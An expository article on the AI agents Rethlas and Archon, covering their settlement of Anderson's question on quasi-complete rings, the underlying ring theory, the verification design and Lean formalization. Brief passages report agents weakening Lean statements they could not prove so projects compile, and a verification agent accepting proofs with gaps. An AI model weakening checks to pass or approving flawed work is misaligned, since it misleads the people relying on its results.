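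c = (x₁ + y₂z)y₁ + (x₂ − y₁z)y₂.

With a suitable z, both new coefficients are transcendental wherever necessary. Call them x₁ and x₂ again, and suppose that y₁ and y₂ have no common prime factor, after dividing out any they had. The next ring comes from the intersection

R[x₁, 1/y₂] ∩ R[x₂, 1/y₁]

by inverting the elements outside M. The intersection contains x₁, because x₁ = (c − x₂y₂)/y₁, and likewise x₂. Heitmann proved that it is a UFD. Ju and colleagues reproduce an argument for this in an appendix: the prime factors of y₁ and y₂ remain prime in the intersection, and inverting them turns it into a ring of polynomials in x₁ over R with some inverses added, which is a UFD.

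Ideals with more generators reduce to this case by induction. Every repair adds elements, which may create new ideals to repair, so the process has to run countably many times.

At positions in the list with no immediate predecessor, such as the first one after all the finite numbers, the construction takes the union of all earlier rings. A union of UFDs need not be a UFD. For example, in the union of the polynomial rings in x, √x, ⁴√x and so on, x can be factored without end. To prevent this, Heitmann requires each new ring to be an A-extension of the ring R before it. This means that prime elements of R remain prime, so an element with a prime factorization keeps it, and that the new ring's size is at most max(ℵ₀, |R|). Bonat and Loepp quote Heitmann's lemma that the union then satisfies every requirement for an N-subring except possibly the limit on size.

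A is the union of all the rings. It is too large to be an N-subring, but no further steps need the size limit. A is a UFD, satisfies both conditions for having completion T, and contains a nonzero element of every nonzero prime of T.

### Jensen's Corollary 2.4

Let T be a complete local ring with maximal ideal M and |T/M| = |T|, and let P be a prime ideal of T. According to the corollary, there is a local UFD A with completion T whose generic formal fibre consists of exactly the primes inside P if and only if either T is a field or a discrete valuation ring and P = (0), or T has depth at least two and

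1. P is not M, and P contains every associated prime of T;
2. P contains no nonzero integer of T;
3. P contains every prime J of T for which ht(J) > depth(T_J) = 1.

Here ht(J) is the height of J, and T_J is the localization of T at J, in which every element outside J has an inverse.

The equality |T/M| = |T| keeps the construction from running out of elements to choose. It rules out power series rings over the rational numbers or a finite field, because those rings are uncountable and their residue fields are not. Jensen needs the equality only for the method and points out that without it the main theorem would be a complete characterization. The depth requirement excludes rings that are not the completion of any UFD.

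P cannot be M because A would then have no nonzero element in M and would be a field. P must contain the associated primes because they consist of zero divisors, and a nonzero element of A cannot become a zero divisor in the completion. P cannot contain a nonzero integer of T because the integers of T all belong to A, and P contains no nonzero element of A.

The condition on J is harder to see. Suppose that A contains a nonzero element of such a J. Jensen shows that J ∩ A would then have height one, so a single element a would generate it. Since J has height at least two, there is a smaller prime I that does not contain a and lies outside the fibre. Then I ∩ A is a nonzero prime inside (a), so it must equal (a), which means that I contains a. This contradiction shows that J belongs to the fibre.

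Jensen calls this condition "by far the most difficult to check" and gives an example where it fails. In the example, T is the ring of power series in x³, x², xy, y and z, which does not contain x. The ideal generated by x³, x², xy and y is one of the primes J, so no UFD with this completion has a trivial generic formal fibre. No such J exists if T is Cohen–Macaulay, meaning that its depth equals its dimension, because every T_J is then Cohen–Macaulay too. The ring that Rethlas chose for T is Cohen–Macaulay.

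If the fibre is trivial, then T is a domain and P = (0), and the first two numbered conditions hold automatically. So every complete Cohen–Macaulay domain T of dimension at least two with |T/M| = |T| is the completion of a weakly quasi-complete UFD.

### A ring that nobody can write down

The corollary proves that A exists without identifying its elements. The axiom of choice guarantees a well-ordering of the tasks but does not provide a particular one, and the construction then selects one element from many suitable candidates at each of uncountably many steps. Different selections can produce different rings. Fleming and colleagues, whose construction works in the same way, warn that "there is really no hope of explicitly describing the final ring A." In general, there is no way to tell whether a particular power series in T belongs to A.

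A proof that uses A can rely only on what the corollary guarantees, which is that A is a local UFD with completion T and the chosen generic formal fibre. These properties are enough to answer Anderson's question, but the Lean version still had to include the entire construction. A separate answer from the chatbot GPT-5.4 Pro uses a ring that Masayoshi Nagata described explicitly in 1962.

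## How Rethlas searches for a proof

Jensen's corollary appeared eight years before Anderson's question and mentions neither of the two properties in that question. To use it, someone had to find it among millions of theorems and recognize that a statement about completions of UFDs bears on sequences of ideals. Rethlas made this connection with the help of Matlas, a theorem search engine that Rethlas's developers had built.

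### The team

The applied mathematician Bin Dong and three colleagues at Peking University, Ruochuan Liu, Liang Xiao and Zaiwen Wen, set up the research group in 2023 to work on AI in mathematics. Dong had moved from traditional methods in computational imaging to deep learning in 2016, according to *北大教授董彬：AI让数学进入更好的时代* (江, 2026), an interview for *China Science Daily*. In the summer of 2023 he asked a group of students when AI would settle a real mathematical conjecture. Most expected it to take ten or twenty years, but Dong said three, according to *北大教授董彬：数学应走出数学，与AI共同进化* (张, 2026).

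Sixteen people wrote the paper on Rethlas and Archon. Thirteen are from Peking University or IQuest Research, the team's main partner, and the others are from Westlake University, Tianjin University and Stanford. Haocheng Ju led the work on Rethlas, and Guoxiong Gao led the work on Archon. The team has published the source code of both agents, the Lean proof and a collection of Rethlas's other results.

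### Two agents in a loop

Rethlas is a set of instructions, tools and files built around an existing language model. Users can switch models by changing a single setting. For Anderson's question, the model was GPT-5.4, running inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which can read and write files and run commands.

One agent writes proofs and another checks them. The generation agent reads the problem from a file and works until it has a complete proof, which it writes up as a "blueprint". The blueprint is a series of lemmas, each with a statement and a proof, and ends with the main theorem in the exact words of the original problem. Only then may the agent ask for verification. According to *Natural-Language Proof Systems*, a set of course notes that goes through the Rethlas code, the verification agent receives the statement, the proof and a run number. It returns a list of critical errors,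 a list of gaps, hints for repairs and a verdict. The verdict may be "correct" only if both lists are empty. Otherwise the generation agent revises the blueprint and submits it again.

The generation agent keeps its work from one round to the next, including partial results and dead ends, while the verification agent starts afresh with every submission. Shurui Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, explains the fresh start by comparison with journals, which send papers to referees because authors tend to believe their own proofs. Liu, who helped build Rethlas, finds that models have the same tendency and that asking them to check themselves reduces errors only slightly. A new instance sees only the finished argument, so it cannot be swayed by the reasoning that led to it.

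The design suits short proofs better than long ones because the generation agent rereads the whole blueprint in every round, including the proofs of lemmas that have already passed, and two agents cannot safely edit the file at the same time. Liu therefore recommends Rethlas for problems whose solution may have a simple logical structure, and says it typically runs for one to five hours.

### The seven skills

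A skill is an instruction file that describes a habit of working mathematicians. Ju and colleagues describe seven skills, which the generation agent can use in any order. The agent assesses its progress, loads a skill that it judges to fit the situation, applies it and assesses again.

The agent can use *Search relevant results* at any stage to find theorems, constructions or background. Its instructions are to query Matlas first and then the web. When a theorem looks promising, the agent should look up the definitions behind it, confirm that it applies, and read the proof, which may contain a useful technique.

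When the agent is stuck, it *constructs toy examples*. It picks a simpler case, such as one of low degree or small dimension, in which both the assumptions and the conclusion hold, and studies how the assumptions produce the conclusion. A discrete valuation ring would be such a case for Anderson's question. When a claim looks doubtful, the agent *constructs counterexamples* by looking for a case that satisfies the assumptions but violates the conclusion. For example, the ring L of fractions whose denominator is not divisible by 5 would disprove the claim that every quasi-complete ring is complete.

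After learning enough from examples, searches and earlier attempts, the agent *proposes subgoal decomposition plans*, which divide the problem into smaller claims. In *direct proving*, it tries to prove the claims in each plan and notes where it gets stuck.

If the agent has tried every plan and none has fully succeeded, it moves on to *recursive proving*. It gives each plan to a separate subagent, along with a list of the difficulties that came up in all the plans, and the subagents work in parallel. A subagent may refine, extend or partly revise its plan, but should not discard it. If these attempts fail too, the agent *identifies key failures*. It compares the failed attempts to look for a recurring obstruction, a way of dividing the problem that never works, or missing background knowledge, and uses what it finds to draw up new plans.

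By November 2026, Liu's list of skills also included consulting the memory, drawing immediate conclusions from the assumptions, and submitting a proof for verification. Liu expects such detailed instructions to become unnecessary as models improve. Liu thinks the separation between writing and checking is more likely to last, because it does not obviously make up for a weakness of the model.

### Working memory

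A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for hours needs notes. Rethlas keeps ten files of notes for each problem, which the agent can add to but not rewrite. According to *Natural-Language Proof Systems*, these include separate files for toy examples, counterexamples, subgoals, proof steps, major decisions, failed paths and the verification agent's reports.

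The agent searches its notes by entering a query. A standard formula called BM25 ranks the notes by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. A query about "formal fibres" finds notes that contain those words but may miss a note that expresses the same idea differently. If the agent consults the file of failed paths, it can avoid exploring the same dead end twice.

### Matlas

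Matlas tries to match statements by meaning rather than wording, because specialists in neighbouring areas often use different terms for the same thing. For example, "weakly quasi-complete" and "trivial generic formal fibre" describe the same domains but share no technical term. A language model turns each statement in the collection into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that statements with similar content tend to have vectors pointing in similar directions.

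Matlas turns the query into a vector as well and ranks the statements by cosine similarity. For vectors u and v with lengths |u| and |v|, this is

(u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| |v|),

which is the cosine of the angle between them. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and point in similar directions, and their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) are perpendicular, and their similarity is 0.

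A theorem with a high score may not apply, or even be true, so the agent still has to read the theorems it finds. Removing one hypothesis can make a theorem false but hardly changes its wording, which means a correct statement and a false one can have almost the same vector.

For Anderson's question, Rethlas used a preliminary version of Matlas. It held about 13.6 million statements from arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers without prior peer review. The team had extracted these statements without processing them further, so a lemma that used notation defined on an earlier page came without the definition.

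*Matlas* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that draws on 435,000 published papers and about 1,900 textbooks. The papers date from 1826 to 2025 and come from 180 journals, which the team selected by how often the proceedings of the International Congress of Mathematicians cite them. A language model finds the definitions and theorems in each document and records which earlier statements each one depends on. The system then expands the statements one layer at a time, starting with those that depend on nothing else, so that each can be understood on its own. The Matlas paper reports 8.07 million statements in this version, and the paper on Rethlas reports 8.51 million.

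The Matlas paper does not measure how often the search engine finds the right theorem. It cites the run on Anderson's question, in which the preliminary version located Jensen's result, as evidence of the engine's value. Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*, tested a comparable engine that covers 9.2 million theorems from arXiv and seven other sources. On queries written by professional mathematicians, it was substantially better than existing tools at finding both the right theorem and the right paper. This shows that the method can work, but the test did not measure Matlas's own performance. Ju and colleagues attribute Rethlas's success largely to Matlas, but they report no run on Anderson's question with web search alone, which would have helped separate Matlas's contribution from the model's.

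Searching the literature can also take the place of reasoning. The version of Rethlas that Liu describes allows literature searches only in even-numbered rounds.

### What the verification agent checks

The verification agent checks each deduction in a blueprint, in order, for errors, skipped steps and vague arguments. If the proof never uses one of the assumptions, the agent considers whether the assumption is unnecessary or the proof has left something out.

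The agent checks cited theorems separately, using Matlas and web search to establish that each theorem exists and that its hypotheses hold in the case at hand. It also looks up the definitions in the source, because papers can use the same word differently, and even a theorem quoted word for word may not apply if its terms have a different meaning. Some algebraists call a ring local only if it is Noetherian, while others (and Mathlib) do not require this. In functional analysis, "quasi-complete" describes a type of vector space and has nothing to do with ideals.

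### How far to trust its approval

Rethlas stopped searching for an answer to Anderson's question when its verification agent approved a proof. Lean later checked the result, so confidence in it doesn't depend on the agent's approval. But most of the proofs Rethlas produces have no Lean version, so it matters how often the agent approves a wrong one.

GPT-5.4 both wrote and checked the proof for Anderson's question. A fresh instance does not receive the reasoning behind a mistake, but it has the same training as the instance that made the mistake, so it may accept the same false step.

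Using two different models does not remove the problem. In a later run on a question about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 wrote the proof and GPT-5.4 checked it. The argument needed a theorem from a copyrighted book that Rethlas could not obtain, so Rethlas cited a theorem from a survey article instead. The survey's proof refers to the book's theorem, but the cited statement lacks the assertion that Rethlas needed. The verification agent accepted the proof, although its instructions require it to check for such gaps. The result was still correct because the book's theorem does contain the assertion.

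The verification agent has done better in the team's wider experience. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Danus*, reused it with minor changes in a larger system and found that it approved almost no faulty proofs on the problems they tried. The exceptions skipped a few steps or relied on a published result that was wrong, which the agent missed because it assumes cited results are correct. This is the developers' own assessment, and they give no error rate. The agent can also be strict. It rejected the drafts from all three Rethlas runs on a problem about matroids, which are structures from combinatorics. Dong told 江 that by late 2025 some leading models were already better than senior doctoral students at spotting flaws in their own reasoning, and that they improved markedly again in February and March 2026.

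Error rates are available for weaker models. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on solutions to research-level problems, allowing each checker to reject at most 5% of the correct ones. A checker that relied on a single verdict from gpt-oss-120b could stay within this limit only by accepting everything. Combining many verdicts by vote rejected 36% of the wrong solutions. The rate rose to 58% when one agent proposed specific errors and another judged whether each was real and serious. GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model, so it would probably reject more of the same wrong solutions. But Nie and colleagues chose weak models to imitate problems that a model can't reliably solve. For a stronger model, those include many open problems.

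## The counterexample Rethlas found in 45 minutes

Rethlas took about 45 minutes to get from Anderson's question to a proof that its verification agent accepted. It usually runs for longer. Ju and colleagues published the proof as Rethlas wrote it, along with a version they edited for readability and an outline of the search.

### Two rounds of searching

Rethlas first searched for the wording of the problem and for the works cited in it. It found the list by Cahen and colleagues, which records the question as open, and the paper in which Farley settled the other half of Problem 8. From these it drew the more tractable goal of constructing a weakly quasi-complete ring with a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete. This step took little insight, because the problem statement already included Anderson's result on quotients, which Rethlas's proof quotes.

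Farley had already proved that the ring of polynomials in two variables over a field, localized at the origin, is never weakly quasi-complete, which made it a candidate for the bad quotient. Rethlas therefore searched Matlas for a weakly quasi-complete ring that has this ring as a quotient. It phrased the query as an existence theorem because Matlas compares statements with statements.

A theorem like that would have answered Anderson's question at once. Matlas instead returned the paper by Fleming and colleagues, which constructs UFDs with a chosen completion and controls the dimensions of their formal fibres. Rethlas noted that this line of research might help to build a counterexample.

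The main theorem in that paper requires the completion T to be a UFD of dimension at least three, so it does not cover the T that Rethlas eventually used, which has dimension two and is not a UFD. If T is a UFD, then every local domain with completion T is a UFD too, so Fleming and colleagues got unique factorization without extra work. For other choices of T, the construction has to preserve unique factorization at every step.

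### Plans A, B and C

Rethlas next drafted three plans. Plan A started from a ring known not to be weakly quasi-complete, ideally the localized polynomial ring from the query. With complex coefficients, this is the ring S. The plan would enlarge S to a weakly quasi-complete ring R by adding a set N of new elements whose products with one another are all zero. Setting the new elements to zero gives S back, so S is a quotient of R.

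Ju and colleagues report that plan A made no clear progress after several attempts. With S as the target it could not have worked. Half of the proof of the criterion for weak quasi-completeness applies to any ideal, prime or not: if the completion of R has a nonzero ideal whose only element in R is 0, then R is not weakly quasi-complete. The completion of S has an ideal like this, generated by the power series f = y − (e^x − 1), and it leads to one in the completion of R. There are two cases:

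- Some element n of N gives a nonzero result when multiplied by any nonzero element of S. The multiples of fn then form an ideal of the required kind.
- Every element of N gives 0 when multiplied by some nonzero element of S. Since R is Noetherian, N has finitely many generators, so a single nonzero b in S gives 0 when multiplied by anything in N. After lifting b and f to the completion of R, the multiples of bf form an ideal of the required kind.

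Plan C also started from a ring S without the weak property, but combined it with a larger ring B that has it. The new ring could consist of all sums of an element of S and an element of the maximal ideal of B. It could also be a fibre product, the set of pairs (s, b) whose entries agree in a common quotient of the two rings. Rethlas was to test whether the elements from B would force every decreasing sequence of ideals with intersection zero into the powers of the maximal ideal.

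This plan also failed. The reason is easy to see in the simplest fibre product, where the entries only have to agree in a common residue field. If the ideals Iₙ violate the weak condition in S, then the pairs (s, 0) with s in Iₙ violate it in the new ring.

Plan B was to use the work on formal fibres to construct a weakly quasi-complete domain A, then divide by a non-prime ideal chosen so that the completion of the quotient has an obvious defect. The plan was on the right track but specified neither the completion nor the ideal.

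### Plan D

While trying these plans, Rethlas kept looking into how local rings relate to their completions and found the paper by Jensen. Ju and colleagues credit Matlas with locating it. But the preliminary version of Matlas covered only statements from arXiv, and Rethlas's proof cites the paper by its journal identifier and lists no arXiv version. So Matlas probably led Rethlas to a later paper that cites Jensen's result, and Rethlas found the result from there.

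For any suitable completion T, Corollary 2.4 of Jensen's paper gives the weakly quasi-complete domain that plan B needed. Rethlas still had to choose T so that a bad quotient would appear. Plan D was to choose a T that is not a UFD.

A Noetherian domain that is not a UFD has a prime ideal Q of height one that is not principal. The ring A from the corollary is a UFD, however, so the elements of A that lie in Q form a principal ideal, generated by some prime element a. In T, this element generates an ideal smaller than Q, and the quotient of A by (a) turns out to lack the weak property. Plan D thus divides by a prime ideal, where plan B had called for one that is not prime. For T, Rethlas proposed

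T = ℂx, y, z/(x² − yz),

the ring of power series in x, y and z with complex coefficients, in which x² and yz count as equal.

Ju and colleagues say the corollary is very hard to discover without expertise in the area and is not obviously related to the problem. An algebraist who knew both the corollary and the criterion in Farley's paper would probably have seen the connection quickly, but few people had reason to know both.

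### The ring T

The real solutions of x² = yz form a double cone with its tip at the origin, and T describes a tiny neighbourhood of the tip. Let M = (x, y, z) be the maximal ideal of T.

**T is a domain.** Replacing x by uv, y by u² and z by v² turns both x² and yz into u²v², so this substitution defines a map from T to the ring of power series in u and v. Rethlas's proof uses this map to identify T with a subring of the power series ring, which is a domain, and concludes that T is a domain. The identification requires the map to be injective, meaning that it sends no nonzero element of T to 0, but Rethlas does not prove this.

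The missing argument is short. Since x² = yz, every element of T can take the form p + xq, where p and q are power series in y and z. The substitution turns it into

p(u², v²) + uv·q(u², v²).

The exponents of u and v are all even in the first part and all odd in the second, so the two parts cannot cancel, and the sum is zero only if p and q are both zero.

So T is the ring of power series in u and v whose terms all have even degree. Like the corresponding ring of polynomials, it is not a UFD.

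**T has dimension two and depth two.** The power series ring in three variables is a domain of dimension three, and imposing one nontrivial equation on it lowers the dimension by one. Since T is also a domain, y is not a zero divisor in T. Setting y to 0 leaves the power series in x and z with x² = 0, where z is not a zero divisor, so the depth is at least two. Depth can never exceed dimension, so the two are equal and T is Cohen–Macaulay.

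**T has as many elements as ℂ.** The corollary requires T and T/M to have the same number of elements. The quotient T/M is ℂ, since setting x, y and z to 0 leaves only the constant term of a series. A countable list of complex coefficients determines each power series, and an infinite string of 0s and 1s can encode each coefficient. Countably many such strings can be interleaved into one, so there are no more power series than complex numbers.

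Rethlas justifies this equality only by remarking that ℂ is uncountable, which is not enough. *On Some Open Problems in Commutative Algebra Resolved by Rethlas* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates the proof and turns the remark into a general claim about all uncountable fields. That claim is false, for example, for a field with ℵ_ω elements, where ℵ_ω is the smallest infinite size larger than all of ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. The proof needs only the case of ℂ, where the claim is true.

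### The prime Q

Let Q = (x, y). Setting x and y to 0 in T also makes x² − yz zero, so the quotient T/Q is the ring of power series in z. This ring is a domain, so Q is prime. Q is nonzero and strictly contained in M, which has height two, so Q has height one.

On the cone, Q corresponds to the line x = y = 0. No single equation defines this line exactly. The plane y = 0 touches the cone along the line, so y vanishes twice there. The plane x = 0 cuts the cone in this line and a second one. In terms of u and v, Q consists of all series in T divisible by u. The natural generator would be u, but u has odd degree and is not in T.

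To prove that Q is not principal, Rethlas uses Q/MQ, a vector space over ℂ in which two elements of Q count as equal if they differ by an element of MQ. If one element generated Q, this space would have dimension at most one, so it is enough to show that x and y are linearly independent in it.

Rethlas's proof that x and y are linearly independent in Q/MQ uses two facts: MQ lies inside M², and neither x nor y is in M², because the equation x² = yz has no terms of degree one. But these facts show only that neither is zero in Q/MQ, and two nonzero vectors can be multiples of each other. The proof also has to show that αx + βy, with α and β complex numbers, is in M² only if both numbers are zero. In terms of u and v, this combination is αuv + βu², whose terms have degree two, while every term of an element of M² has degree at least four. So α and β must both be zero, and Q is not principal.

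This gap is also in the edited version of the proof and in the restatement by Jiang and colleagues.

### From T to the UFD A

Rethlas applies Jensen's corollary to T with the prime ideal P = (0), which makes the generic formal fibre trivial. All the hypotheses hold:

| Hypothesis | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| T is complete. | T is a quotient of a power series ring, which is complete. |
| T has as many elements as T/M. | Both have as many elements as ℂ. |
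| T has depth at least two. | The list y, z meets the definition. |
| P is not M. | M contains x, which is not zero. |
| P contains every associated prime of T. | T is a domain, so (0) is its only associated prime. |
| P contains no nonzero integer. | P contains only 0. |
| P contains every prime J whose height exceeds the depth of T_J, where that depth is one. | There is no such J. |

Rethlas derives the last hypothesis from the fact that T is Cohen–Macaulay. In dimension two, one can also check it directly. A prime J that violated the hypothesis would have height at least two, so it would have to be M. But localizing T at M changes nothing, so the depth there is two, not one. Jensen points out that the hypothesis holds trivially for every ring that satisfies Serre's condition (S2), and Cohen–Macaulay rings do.

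The corollary therefore gives a local UFD A with completion T such that every nonzero prime ideal of T contains a nonzero element of A. The ring A has dimension two because a Noetherian local ring has the same dimension as its completion.

### Why A has the weak property but not the strong one

Every nonzero prime of A's completion contains a nonzero element of A, so A is weakly quasi-complete by the criterion in Farley's paper. The rest of the proof constructs a quotient of A that is not weakly quasi-complete.

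Let q = Q ∩ A, a prime ideal of A. It is nonzero because Q is nonzero, and it is not the maximal ideal of A, because that ideal generates M in T and Q would then contain M. Since A has dimension two, q has height one. (Rethlas derives the height from faithful flatness, a general property of completions.) In a UFD every prime of height one is principal, so q = aA for some prime element a of A.

The ideal aT that a generates in T is contained in Q. If aT were prime, it would equal Q, because aT is nonzero and Q is a prime of height one. But Q is not principal, so aT is not prime.

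The proof does not identify a, but x and y serve as examples. If a were x, T/aT would describe the two lines where the plane x = 0 cuts the cone. The product yz = x² would be zero in T/aT, although neither y nor z is. If a were y, T/aT would describe a single line counted twice, and x would be a nonzero element whose square is zero. Like the completion of the looped curve's local ring, T/aT is not a domain in either case.

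The quotient A/aA is a domain because a is prime in A, and it has dimension one because A has dimension two and (a) has height one. Its completion is T/aT, which is not a domain. Anderson's result on one-dimensional domains therefore implies that A/aA is not weakly quasi-complete, and his result on quotients then implies that A is not quasi-complete. So A is a weakly quasi-complete Noetherian local ring that is not quasi-complete, and the answer to Anderson's question is no.

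### A shorter ending

Rethlas could have finished the proof without the one-dimensional quotient. According to Anderson's chapter, a ring is quasi-complete exactly when every ideal of its completion can be generated by elements of the ring. A fails this condition because the elements of A that lie in the ideal Q are the multiples of a, and in T they generate only aT, which is smaller than Q.

This approach also yields a specific sequence of ideals for which the strong condition fails, built like the one in the proof of the criterion for the weak property. Let

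Aₙ = (Q + Mⁿ) ∩ A.

As in that proof, these ideals decrease and their intersection is Q ∩ A, which here is aA. Let w be an element of Q that is not in aT. Then, for some k, w is not in aT + M^k either. For every n ≥ k, the ideal Aₙ contains an element rₙ that differs from w by an element of Mⁿ. If rₙ were in aA + m^k, where m is the maximal ideal of A, then w would be in aT + M^k, a contradiction. So none of the ideals Aₙ is contained in aA + m^k, whereas the strong condition would require at least one to be.

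Both endings also work with xⁿ = yz in place of x² = yz, for any n ≥ 2. More generally, any complete Cohen–Macaulay local domain of dimension two that is not a UFD and has as many elements as its residue field leads to a counterexample in the same way. If T is a UFD, such as the ring of power series in u and v, the corollary still provides a weakly quasi-complete ring A. But every prime of height one in T is then principal, so aT may well equal Q, and the argument does not produce a bad quotient.

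### The text that the verification agent accepted

Rethlas's own write-up consists of three lemmas and a theorem. The first lemma introduces T and Q, the second obtains A, and the third proves the weak property and finds the bad quotient. The write-up doesn't explain the choice of T, and the result on quotients, which explains the whole strategy, appears only in the last few lines. Rethlas copied out each cited theorem in full, with the paper and the theorem's number, so a checker can more easily compare the citation with its source.

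The edited version begins with the definitions, the strategy and the two conditions A must satisfy. The wording of the lemmas is almost unchanged. Ju and colleagues write that they edited only the exposition, not the logic, and a comparison of the two texts supports this.

The verification agent is supposed to reject a proof if it finds any gap, but it accepted this one despite the three thinly justified steps. Ju and colleagues say a human mathematician would consider the missing details negligible. That is fair for the injectivity of the map and the size of T, where the proof uses a true and standard fact without proving it. But the reason given for x and y being linearly independent does not imply that they are, though one more line repairs the argument.

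Shiji Lyu also verified the proof, according to Jiang and colleagues. Lean doesn't accept unproved or insufficiently justified claims, so Archon had to prove each of these steps in full.

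## How Archon turns a proof into Lean code, and its trial on First Proof

Formalizing a proof usually takes far longer than writing it in prose. Before using Archon to formalize Rethlas's proof, the team tried it on two problems from First Proof, a set of ten research questions that mathematicians released in February 2026 while keeping their answers secret.

### Why one long session failed

At first, Ju and colleagues gave a single agent tools and written advice and let it decide how to proceed. When the agent met a hard lemma late in a long session, it tended to stall or stop trying. By then its context, the text that the language model reads before each action, held many failed attempts and the agent's own remarks about the lemma's difficulty. Ju and colleagues describe the link between this kind of context and the agent's behavior as a correlation they observed, not the result of an experiment.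 A likely reason for it is that language models continue the text in front of them, and another report of failure is a natural continuation of a long record of failure.

They largely ended the stalling by dividing the work between two agents. The Plan Agent starts with a fresh context, breaks the remaining work into tasks and writes guidance for each one. The Lean Agent receives one limited task and writes the code. When it gets stuck, it sends a diagnosis back to the Plan Agent, which can then change the strategy without all the failed attempts in its context.

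Rethlas also relies on fresh contexts, but to keep its verification agent from seeing the reasoning that led to a proof. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) describes a system closer to Archon, in which only a planning agent may change the plan and a Lean agent works on one statement at a time. Another agent answers true-or-false questions, such as whether a statement that is hard to prove is correct.

### From placeholders to a finished proof

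Archon works in three phases. The first is scaffolding, in which the Lean Agent reads the prose proof, divides it into files, and states the definitions and lemmas in Lean with `sorry` in place of each missing proof. For Rethlas's claim that the prime Q is not principal, this means defining T and Q and stating the claim without yet proving it. Lean can already check whether the main theorem follows from the lemmas, which can expose a bad choice of lemmas before anyone spends days proving them. Archon can revise the scaffold later.

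In the proving phase, the Lean Agent tries to replace the placeholders with proofs, and the Plan Agent reconsiders the approach whenever an attempt fails. Several Lean Agents can work at the same time on placeholders that don't depend on one another.

In the last phase, verification and polish, Archon confirms that the project compiles and contains no `sorry`. It also looks for the command `axiom`, which makes Lean accept a statement without proof, and for similar loopholes. Then it shortens proofs and turns repeated arguments into separate lemmas.

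The polished code is still well below Mathlib's standard. Proofs often run to hundreds of lines because Archon follows the written proof step by step where an experienced Lean user would find a shorter way. Its lemmas tend to be too specific to reuse elsewhere, and their names don't follow Mathlib's conventions. None of this affects correctness, but people would have to rewrite much of the code before Mathlib could include it.

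A project can also compile because an agent has weakened a statement that it could not prove. In the First Proof trial, a person checked the final statements for this. The team, which publishes its code under the name frenzymath, later added a safeguard. In version 0.2.0 of *Archon*, a mathematician can list statements that no agent may change.

Archon runs commands without asking permission, so it could delete files or send data over the internet. The team reports no harm in its experiments but recommends running Archon from an account with few privileges or inside an isolated container.

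### Searching Mathlib with LeanSearch

Before proving a lemma, Archon should find out whether Mathlib already contains it. LeanSearch takes queries in ordinary language and finds matching entries in Mathlib, which are written in code. *LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that the team published in May 2026. A language model first writes a plain description of every entry, starting with those that depend on no others, so it can use earlier descriptions to explain later entries. LeanSearch then turns descriptions and queries into vectors and compares them, as Matlas does. A second model reads the 50 best matches alongside the query and reorders them by how likely each is to be relevant.

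On 946 test queries, this version scored 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards placing the right entry near the top of the list. The next-best search engine scored 0.53.

A harder task is to find all the lemmas that a proof needs, since the theorem may share no vocabulary with them. Gao and colleagues give the example of proving, for a prime p, that the polynomial

(xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) = 1 + x + … + xᵖ⁻¹

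has no nontrivial factorization over the integers. The usual textbook proof makes a substitution and applies a test called Eisenstein's criterion. In Lean it is easier to use the cyclotomic polynomials, a well-studied family that Mathlib covers. One entry in Mathlib gives the identity above, another identifies the sum as the p-th cyclotomic polynomial, and a third states that cyclotomic polynomials are irreducible. But nothing in the question suggests searching for "cyclotomic".

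LeanSearch v2 has a second mode for such cases. A language model sketches a proof, searches for a lemma to support each step, and revises the sketch up to three times if Mathlib does not support it. On 69 research-level theorems, the first ten results included 46% of the groups of lemmas that experts had marked as necessary, compared with 38% for the best competing system.

Better search also led to more proofs. The same proof-writing program solved 20% of the test problems with LeanSearch v2, 16% with the next-best search engine and 4% without a search engine. The gain for Archon may be smaller. Gao and colleagues point out that a capable agent can reword a failed query or prove the missing lemma itself.

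### Other tools

When the prose proof leaves out an argument, the Lean Agent can ask another language model for one. It usually sends a single request to Google's Gemini, but Archon can use Rethlas for a substantial obstacle. The public version of Archon includes only the single request. The team says this works about as well as the more elaborate method it uses internally, probably because Claude checks and improves the answers. A wrong answer wastes time but cannot end up in a finished proof, since Lean would reject it.

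Archon reads Lean's error messages and also keeps notes on its design decisions, failed approaches and useful techniques. The notes remain available after a session restarts or Claude Code condenses a context that has grown too long.

People can also guide Archon by writing a hint in a particular file, which the Plan Agent receives once, in its next round of planning. They can also leave a comment in the Lean code, where it stays for any agent that works on that Lean file.

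### Two questions from First Proof

In *First Proof*, eleven mathematicians (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) wanted to know whether AI could answer research questions without an expert's help. They collected ten questions from their own work, most of which came from lemmas in larger projects. Each question had a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online. The mathematicians posted the answers in encrypted form and released them on 13 February.

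The next day, OpenAI published answers to all ten problems from an internal model that was still in training. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), staff sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy, asked for more detail after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI judged that five answers, including those to Problems 4 and 6, had a high chance of being correct. It had at first thought the same of its answer to Problem 2 but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

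The Peking University team gave Archon OpenAI's proofs of Problems 4 and 6, both of which Google's system Aletheia had failed to solve. Mathlib already covered most of what the proofs needed, and their difficulty lay in long symbolic arguments, which suit formalization. The team excluded Problems 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 because they required theories that Mathlib lacked, such as stochastic partial differential equations and equivariant homotopy theory. In Problems 8, 9 and 10, much of the difficulty was in finding the right construction or algorithm, such as an efficient way to solve a large system of equations in Problem 10. The trial therefore used the problems that suited Archon best, and success on them is weak evidence of how it would do on the other eight.

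Problem 6 is about graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with edges joining some of them. For a number ε between 0 and 1, a set S of vertices is ε-light if, however one assigns numbers to the vertices, the squared differences along the edges inside S add up to at most ε times the total for all edges. The question is whether there is a constant c > 0 such that every graph with n vertices has an ε-light set of at least cεn vertices. If every pair of vertices is joined, a set of two or more vertices is ε-light exactly when it has at most εn members, so no bound much larger than εn can hold for every graph. OpenAI's proof shows that c = 1/256 works.

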